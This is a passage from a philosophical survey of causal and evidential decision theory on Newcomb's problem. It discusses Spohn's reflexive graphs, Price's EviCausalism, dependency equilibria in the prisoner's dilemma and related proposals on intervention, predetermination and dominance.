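In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016), Stern reaches one-boxing from a similar graph by a different route. He returns to this route in *Decision and Intervention* (2019). An intervention on an act is a cause that sets the act independently of its other causes in the graph. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that EDT and CDT disagree only about whether an agent intervenes when deciding. If the agent does intervene, the act is uncorrelated with the prediction and the agent should take both boxes; otherwise the correlation remains and the agent should take one.

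Stern argues, against Pearl, that some agents shouldn't regard themselves as intervening. If the predictor is right in every possible case, the agent has no way to act independently of what the predictor relied on. The same can be true of a fallible predictor. If it is right 95 percent of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily, its errors have nothing to do with the agent, who can't escape the correlation by deciding differently. For an agent who isn't intervening, the expected value of one-boxing is then $950,000 and that of two-boxing is $51,000. On a simple rule that weighs the possibility that the agent is intervening against the possibility that she isn't, which Stern later refines, two-boxing is better only if she is at least about 99.9 percent confident that she is intervening.

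Schwarz adds that intervening in the technical sense can differ from doing something in the ordinary sense. If random electromagnetic fluctuations fixed what an agent did, they would count as interventions even though the agent had no control over them. An agent can therefore make a real choice without intervening in the technical sense.

A disadvantage of Stern's approach, which Spohn's avoids, is that it may depart from the causalist's advice and tell people not to smoke even if smoking is harmless. Smokers can seldom be certain that their genes didn't influence their intention to smoke, so Stern thinks they should give some weight to the correlation between the intention and cancer. Whether he advises them to abstain depends on the probabilities and how much they enjoy smoking. Spohn considers only what the decision causes, whereas Stern also considers what can be inferred from the intention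 about its causes, which lets him recommend one box even in some cases that fit Eells's graph.

### Agents who have never heard of the boxes

In the toxin puzzle the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may first hear about the boxes when standing in front of them, long after the prediction. It is hard to see how a decision made then could have influenced the predictor.

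Spohn answers that such an agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this only by deliberating. People believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it, and when they deliberate they often find they had already made up their minds. The predictor could have observed the agent's consistent rationality and inferred the commitment from it. Spohn admits that this "may be the weak part" of his account, but insists that it is the only weak part.

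The comparison with beliefs is only partly apt. Someone who has never thought about whether polar bears live in Africa already has the information needed to answer the question. An agent who has never heard of Newcomb's problem may have general habits of reasoning that will lead to one-boxing, but these habits are more like the unknown factor in Eells's graph than like a decision about the boxes. If the predictor relied on them, we need a reason to count them as part of the decision.

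Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to supply one with a "friendly amendment" to Spohn. They treat a decision as an extended process, which begins no later than the predictor's interview with the agent and ends when the agent takes the box. A rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions cohere over time, so the early part of the process is closely connected with the final choice. The agent may change their mind several times, but the predictor can recognise signs of how the process will end. Viger, Hoefer and Viger assume that the predictor's success is no accident, and would take both boxes if it had merely been lucky so far.

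They compare the process to a golf swing. Golfers need a good follow-through even though the ball has left the club before the follow-through begins. A golfer with an injured shoulder might reason that nothing after impact can affect the ball, and so plan to stop the swing as soon as the ball is gone. This golfer will keep hitting bad shots, because planning to stop changes the earlier part of the swing. Similarly, an agent who means to take both boxes at the last moment will already have shown signs of this at the interview.

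The golf analogy is a good argument against planning to two-box. But if a sudden noise makes a golfer stop her swing just after a clean strike, the ball still flies well. A two-boxer can likewise say that the million stays in the box if an agent who planned to one-box changes course after the boxes are filled. Coherence itself doesn't favour one box either, since a lifelong two-boxer who takes both boxes is coherent. Viger and colleagues accept that the final choice doesn't put the million in the box or turn the agent into the kind of person who gets it. They say the choice "reveals her nature", which makes it evidence, and a causalist doesn't generally count evidence as a reason to act. To get from coherence to one-boxing, they rely on the backtracking counterfactuals that Horgan defended.

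They also consider a substitute who replaces a player who has fallen ill. The predictor never assessed the substitute, so they agree that the substitute should take both boxes. They count it in their favour that their view distinguishes this case from the original, whereas standard CDT recommends taking both boxes in each. But a two-boxer will reply that both players should take both boxes, because neither can change what is in them.

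Predictions made in the remote past, before the agent has any thoughts, are harder to accommodate. Viger and colleagues say that the predictor could foresee the whole causal chain leading to the choice, which places the common cause in the remote past too. However, the smoker's gene also starts a causal chain that leads to a choice. If an early link in the chain can count as the start of the decision, it is hard to see why the gene can't, and then the advice to smoke may no longer hold. Spohn's stricter account keeps that advice because it requires the decision to be the agent's own state of mind.

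### What is left to choose?

In Spohn's reflexive model, agents know their present decision with certainty, a condition he takes from Eells. This condition threatens his argument in two ways. Agents who already know what they have decided seem to have nothing left to choose. And if they know their decision, their act gives them no further evidence about the prediction, as Eells argued, even when the decision is the common cause.

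Spohn deals with both problems by removing the decision node, the agent's certainty about the decision, and all the probabilities that follow from that certainty, including the agent's probability for each act. The probability of the prediction given each decision remains, and it provides the figures 0.99 and 0.01. He argues that the ordinary model then contains everything needed to determine the best act, because an agent's belief that they will do something doesn't help make it the best thing to do. This is plausible in everyday cases, such as when someone who knows that they will order the soup still orders it because they like soup.

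But the reply makes deliberation look more like finding out what one's beliefs and desires already require than like making up one's mind. Spohn accepts this for an agent who was committed all along. Stern, following Michael Dummett, gives a more natural account of choice when something has already determined the act. On this account, agents who don't know which box they will take, and believe they will do whatever they decide, can still rule out possibilities by deciding. Spohn can't fully adopt this account, because it requires agents not to know what they will do. Stern says agents have no decision to make if they know of earlier behaviour of theirs that necessitates a particular act.

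### Taking both boxes after all

An orthodox causalist can accept most of Spohn's argument and treat an early decision to one-box like a disposition to one-box. Either is worth having before the prediction, but neither gives the agent a reason to leave the $1,000 behind afterwards. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, concludes from both puzzles that an agent can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it.

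Spohn replies that an agent who expects to decide again hasn't yet decided. He grants that people change their minds. A woman may sincerely promise to marry and two weeks later just as firmly refuse. Looking back, we can say she decided twice. But if, when she promised, she had expected to reconsider, she would not really have decided. His graphs show the agent's own point of view, so they allow only one decision for each act.

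This explains why an agent can't win the million by planning to one-box and then switching, but it doesn't show that switching would be irrational for an agent who finds at the boxes that they can. In his early paper, Spohn acknowledges a debt to resolute choice, the view that it can be rational to carry out an earlier plan even if one would choose differently when starting afresh. In the 2012 paper, he says that nobody knows the correct general rule for a series of decisions, but that this doesn't affect Newcomb's problem because his model of it contains only one decision. Orthodox causalists disagree that the problem involves only one.

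The disagreement is sharpest if the agent can see into the opaque box before choosing. Viger and colleagues argue that this version conflicts with the predictor's 99 percent accuracy, since some players could look at the contents, infer the prediction, and do the opposite. If such players are rare enough, Viger and colleagues still recommend a strategy of taking only the opaque box, because the predictor will probably have filled it for an agent with that strategy. This agent would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million, and would get nothing in the rare case where the opaque box is empty. A causalist who thinks the agent can still decide after looking needs to add a second decision node to the graph, after the prediction, and truncated reduction then recommends taking both boxes.

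## Proposals that revise what it is for an outcome to depend on a choice

Horgan and Spohn both grant that taking a box has no influence on what is in it. Huw Price disputes this in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011). In his view, whether an agent should count something as an effect of a choice depends on the evidence the agent has while deliberating. By that standard, a good enough predictor's forecast is an effect of the choice, and a causalist can take one box for causalist reasons.

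### From chance to causation

Price starts from Lewis's views about chance. Lewis held that someone who knows a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads should be 50 percent confident that it will. He called this the Principal Principle, and he made an exception for "inadmissible evidence", such as a crystal ball's report of how the coin will land. If an agent knows that a fair coin will land heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses, it would be a blunder to stay 50 percent confident of heads on each toss.

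Price applies Lewis's exception to a bet. God offers an agent a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if the agent correctly bets heads and $50 if the agent correctly bets tails. Satan, who can see the future, adds that the coin lands tails on about 99 percent of the occasions when the agent bets. Based on the coin's chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. Based on Satan's information, heads is worth $1 and tails $49.50, so tails is the better bet under the exception.

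If the agent may also decline to bet, Satan's information gives only the probability of tails given that the agent bets, and Lewis's version of CDT ignores probabilities that are conditional on acts. Price concludes that CDT then uses the 50 percent chance and recommends heads. Lewis would have to give up his exception, give up his decision theory, or let his advice depend on an option that nobody would take.

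Lewis has a better reply, which is that CDT uses the agent's overall probability of heads, and this depends on how likely the agent thinks they are to bet. The bet is free, so the agent should be almost certain of betting, which brings the probability of heads close to 1 percent. On these payoffs, CDT recommends tails to anyone more than about 34 percent confident that they will bet. Price would object that agents have no probabilities for their own acts while they deliberate. He sums this up as "deliberation crowds out prediction", a phrase he borrows from Wlodek Rabinowicz, who rejects the idea.

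Price's next case is closer to Newcomb's problem. Tomorrow the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. Satan reports that the coin lands tails for 99 percent of people who take one box and heads for 99 percent of those who take both. Taking both still pays $1,000 more however the coin lands, so CDT recommends it. Lewis can recommend it too without contradicting himself, because his exception concerns how confident to be, and a two-boxer can be 99 percent confident that the opaque box will be empty. CDT and EDT already disagreed about whether such confidence is a reason to take one box.

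The case for one box therefore depends more on Price's positive proposal than on any inconsistency in Lewis. Ned Hall had removed the need for Lewis's exception by treating chance as an expert on evidence. If a rational person ought to change their confidence because of Satan's report, then the chances were not what they seemed. The chance of tails is then higher if the agent takes one box. Causes normally raise the chances of their effects, so it is natural to say that taking one box helps to cause tails.

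Price extends this to causation in general. On his view, which he calls EviCausalism, an outcome B causally depends on an act A if an expert agent, working out the value of doing A, would assign B a different probability given A than otherwise. This makes CDT and EDT agree, because an agent's causal beliefs then describe the conditional probabilities that EDT uses. Phyllis McKay had suggested more modestly in 2004 that the predictor's accuracy is itself a reason to suspect causal influence.

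An obvious objection is that this only changes the meaning of "cause". Price replies that we may keep the old meaning, but must then admit that causal beliefs are a bad guide in Newcomb's problem, just as chances are a bad guide for someone with a crystal ball, so the agent takes one box either way. Two-boxers keep the old meaning and insist that causal beliefs in that sense should always guide rational choice, and Price thinks they need to explain why. Lewis had similarly told defenders of rival theories of chance not to call anything "chance" unless they could show why knowing about it should constrain belief.

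### Smoking and random choice

Price advises the smoker to smoke. In his view, people who treat their choice as evidence about their genes are mistaken about probability. We can check this by imagining a lottery that assigns some people to smoke and others to abstain. The gene would be equally common in both groups, so an agent should ignore the correlation between smoking and the gene.

The same test decides Newcomb's problem. Suppose a lottery assigns players to take one box or both. If the predictor foresees even the lottery's result, the one-box group ends up richer, and the agent should take one box. Price accepts that a realistic predictor would fail to predict random choices, and that the agent should then take both boxes. His view therefore permits smoking, but it recommends one box only if the predictor has something like second sight. It does not support one-boxing in Spohn's case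 if the lottery is held after the predictor has read the agent's decision, because the lottery's result is then unrelated to that decision.

Price still has to show that agents should treat their own deliberate choices like the results of a lottery. He argues that agents who learned beforehand of something correlated with their act could do the opposite of what the correlation predicts. He concludes that a free agent can't regard an act as correlated with anything they might learn before deciding. This doesn't follow, because someone who learns that they have the gene could abstain but may still be more likely than other people to smoke.

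The argument also threatens one-boxing. The agent could learn what is in an ordinary opaque box before choosing, by lifting the lid or asking a friend who has looked. Price's own principle implies that the agent should then treat the choice as uncorrelated with the contents and take both boxes. Price can avoid this conclusion only if nobody could tell the agent in advance whether the million is there, a much stranger situation than the one Nozick described. However, he doubts that an agent who believes the usual story about the predictor and can see into both boxes has a choice at all.

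### Must a two-boxer bet on heads?

Price compares two-boxers to a "mad-dog objectivist" about chance, who bets on heads whatever Satan says and regards the winnings of those who bet on tails as a reward for irrationality. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) reply that a causalist can accept the comparison and bet on heads. A causalist who does this expects to lose, just as two-boxers already expect to find the opaque box empty.

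They also reject Price's answer to the question two-boxers put to one-boxers, "Why ain't you richer?" Price says that a one-boxer who had taken both boxes would have got only $1,000, so one-boxers have no missed $1,000 to regret. But two-boxers have always given a similar defense of their own choice, that they would have got nothing by taking one box. That defense never persuaded one-boxers, and two-boxers have no more reason to accept Price's.

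Bourne and Caddick Bourne conclude that each side can make the other look absurd without showing that it is irrational. They liken this to a person who rejects superstition, walks under a ladder, and immediately trips and loses their keys down a drain. This person looks ridiculous but has made no mistake. The comparison is fair to both sides, but it gives no guidance to someone who actually faces the boxes. Causalists also don't have to bet on heads in the coin game. If they may assign probabilities to their own acts, they can bet on tails and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

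### Dependency equilibria

Spohn revises how game theorists let one player's choice depend on another's, without changing the notion of causation. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each cell below gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
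| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, both players still do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that each player faces a Newcomb problem if the two are similar enough. The other player's act takes the place of the prediction, and the extra 1 takes the place of the $1,000.

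The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently and neither can gain by changing only their own act. Mutual defection is the only one here. Spohn drops the assumption of independence. He starts with a joint probability distribution over the pairs of acts, and calculates the value of each of Ann's acts from the probability of Bob's acts given hers:

E(a) = Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b)

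Here u(a, b) is Ann's payoff when she does a and Bob does b. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability is at least as good, on this measure, as any alternative open to the same player. For example, suppose the players both cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and reach each mixed outcome with probability 0.125. Whatever Ann does, Bob does the same with probability 0.75. Cooperating is worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, so neither player can do better.

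The definition needs an addition for cases where some act has probability zero. If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability of Bob's acts given that Ann defects is undefined. Spohn therefore considers sequences of distributions that give every outcome a nonzero probability and approach the distribution in question. That distribution is an equilibrium if, for some such sequence, the acts actually played are best in the limit.

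Mutual cooperation passes this test. For each whole number n from 3 upwards, give mutual defection the probability 1/n, each mixed outcome 1/n², and mutual cooperation the rest. The values of Ann's two acts are then:

E(cooperate) = 2 × (n² − n − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

E(defect) = (n + 3) / (n + 1)

| | n = 10 | n = 100 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.978 | 1.9998 | 2 |
| Defect | 1.182 | 1.020 | 1 |

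As n grows, defection becomes very unlikely, but the mixed outcomes become unlikely much faster, so if Ann does defect, Bob has almost certainly defected too. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Bob, and certain cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

The result depends heavily on the choice of sequence. Suppose instead that each player independently defects with probability 1/n. These distributions also approach certain cooperation, but Bob now almost certainly cooperates even if Ann defects, so defecting is worth 3 in the limit. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. It shows that cooperation is best for players who believe their choices are linked in the right way, but not whether they should believe this.

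Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation gives each player at least as much as any other dependency equilibrium of this game, but choosing it for that reason requires a further principle. Some dependency equilibria are bad. In a later paper with Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus, Spohn describes a game in which both players get 2 if they both choose the first option, 1 if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. If each is certain that the other's choice will differ from their own, both expect nothing whichever option they choose, and this is also a dependency equilibrium.

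### What could link the players' choices?

Spohn put the idea aside for many years because it seemed to require a causal loop, with each choice influencing the other. He later decided that a common cause would be enough. In the original story the prisoners are partners in crime. Spohn and his co-authors suggest that a long career together could have linked their beliefs and desires, and that they need not give up those links when the police separate them. The prisoners remain free to break the links, and if they do, they defect.

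This explains how their choices could be correlated, but it fits poorly with Spohn's argument for one-boxing, in which the agent's decision causes the prediction. Ann's decision doesn't cause Bob's unless they are still influencing each other as they make up their minds. If their shared past shapes both decisions, it plays the same role as the gene in the smoking case. Under Spohn's truncated reduction, Ann should then ignore the correlation and defect.

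The definition itself also doesn't give a causalist's answer about smoking. It uses the same conditional probabilities as EDT, so if we treat cancer as the other player's act, it favours abstaining. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus accept that dependency equilibria build on EDT much as Nash equilibria build on CDT. They add that the concept isn't committed to EDT, because a causal story can explain the linked beliefs. A causalist therefore has to judge the causal story separately in each case.

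### The mathematics of dependency equilibria

Spohn called the calculation of these equilibria "a messy business", and mathematicians have since studied it. When every act has a positive probability, a dependency equilibrium requires all of a player's acts to have the same conditional expected payoff. In *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, Portakal and Sturmfels (2022) study the polynomial equations that express this condition, and call the set of solutions the Spohn variety. For two players with two acts each, this set is typically an elliptic curve. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) describes software for computing the equations.

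Cases in which some act has probability zero are harder. Portakal and Windisch (2024) propose two alternative definitions for them and prove that every Nash equilibrium lies on the Spohn variety. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) shows that every Nash equilibrium of a two-by-two game is a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's own definition, but not under a slightly stricter one.

This work also shows how permissive the concept of dependency equilibrium is. According to *Game theory of undirected graphical models* (2024), the set of dependency equilibria with all acts in play is, for typical payoffs, either empty or of the same dimension as the Spohn variety, which is four for three players with two acts each. The paper narrows the set by using a graph to specify which players' choices may depend on each other. In some games, the resulting "conditional independence equilibria" can still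 be better for everyone than the Nash equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) continues this work and places these equilibria between Nash and dependency equilibria. Such a graph records which correlations the players believe in, but a causalist would still want to know what produces them.

### Experiments, predetermination and dominance

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes measuring causal efficacy by imagined experiments, as a pharmacist tests a drug, instead of deriving it from axioms. The result depends on what the experiment varies. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing yields $1,000 more. If we vary the decision theory that people follow before the predictor examines them, those whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get the million. Greene prefers the second experiment, which favours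 one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent. It also seems to permit smoking in the smoking lesion problem, since adopting a theory that recommends smoking gives nobody the gene. But a two-boxer can accept both results and say that only the first bears on what to do once the boxes are filled.

Kment holds that the right rule depends on whether the agent thinks facts beyond their influence have already determined the act. He discusses a bet, devised by Arif Ahmed, on the proposition that the past and the laws of nature make it impossible for the agent to raise an arm now. Raising the arm wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down wins $1 if the proposition is true and loses $10 if it is false. Standard CDT recommends raising the arm, which pays $9 more in either case. But an agent who is certain of determinism knows that raising it will lose $1 and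 keeping it down will win $1.

Kment therefore evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the facts the agent can't influence. This gives the same answer as EDT if the agent thinks those facts determine the act, and the same answer as CDT if the agent thinks they don't. An unsure agent takes a weighted average of the values the two theories assign. If the weight is the agent's confidence in predetermination, and the earlier figures hold either way, one-boxing has the higher value once that confidence exceeds about 0.1 percent. In the smoking case, however, abstaining has the higher value once it exceeds one in six, unless what smokers know about themselves removes the correlation. A convinced determinist might then have to give up a harmless pleasure, which few causalists would accept.

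Ahmed's bet counts against the principle that an agent should never choose an option that does worse than another whatever the facts beyond their influence are. Spencer and Wells also reject this principle in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, but they remain two-boxers. In one of their cases, an agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the $100 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take box A, and in box A if it predicted box B. If it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The expected contents of the boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But whichever box the agent takes will probably be empty, so Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope. They adapt cases like this into counterexamples to the dominance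 principle.

Their new argument for two-boxing is that an agent should take the option that would in fact pay the most, when the agent can be guided by it. The agent can't be guided by it in the envelope case, knowing only that some box would pay more than $40 but not which one. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can, because they know that taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more than taking one. A one-boxer therefore can't win the debate just by refuting the dominance principle. Price would still resist this argument, because he denies that the million would be there if a successful one-boxer had taken both boxes.

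Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, agents consider what would follow if their decision procedure produced a different output, including in the predictor's model of them. The theory recommends taking one box. It also recommends smoking in the case where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, since the gene doesn't depend on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a rival to CDT.
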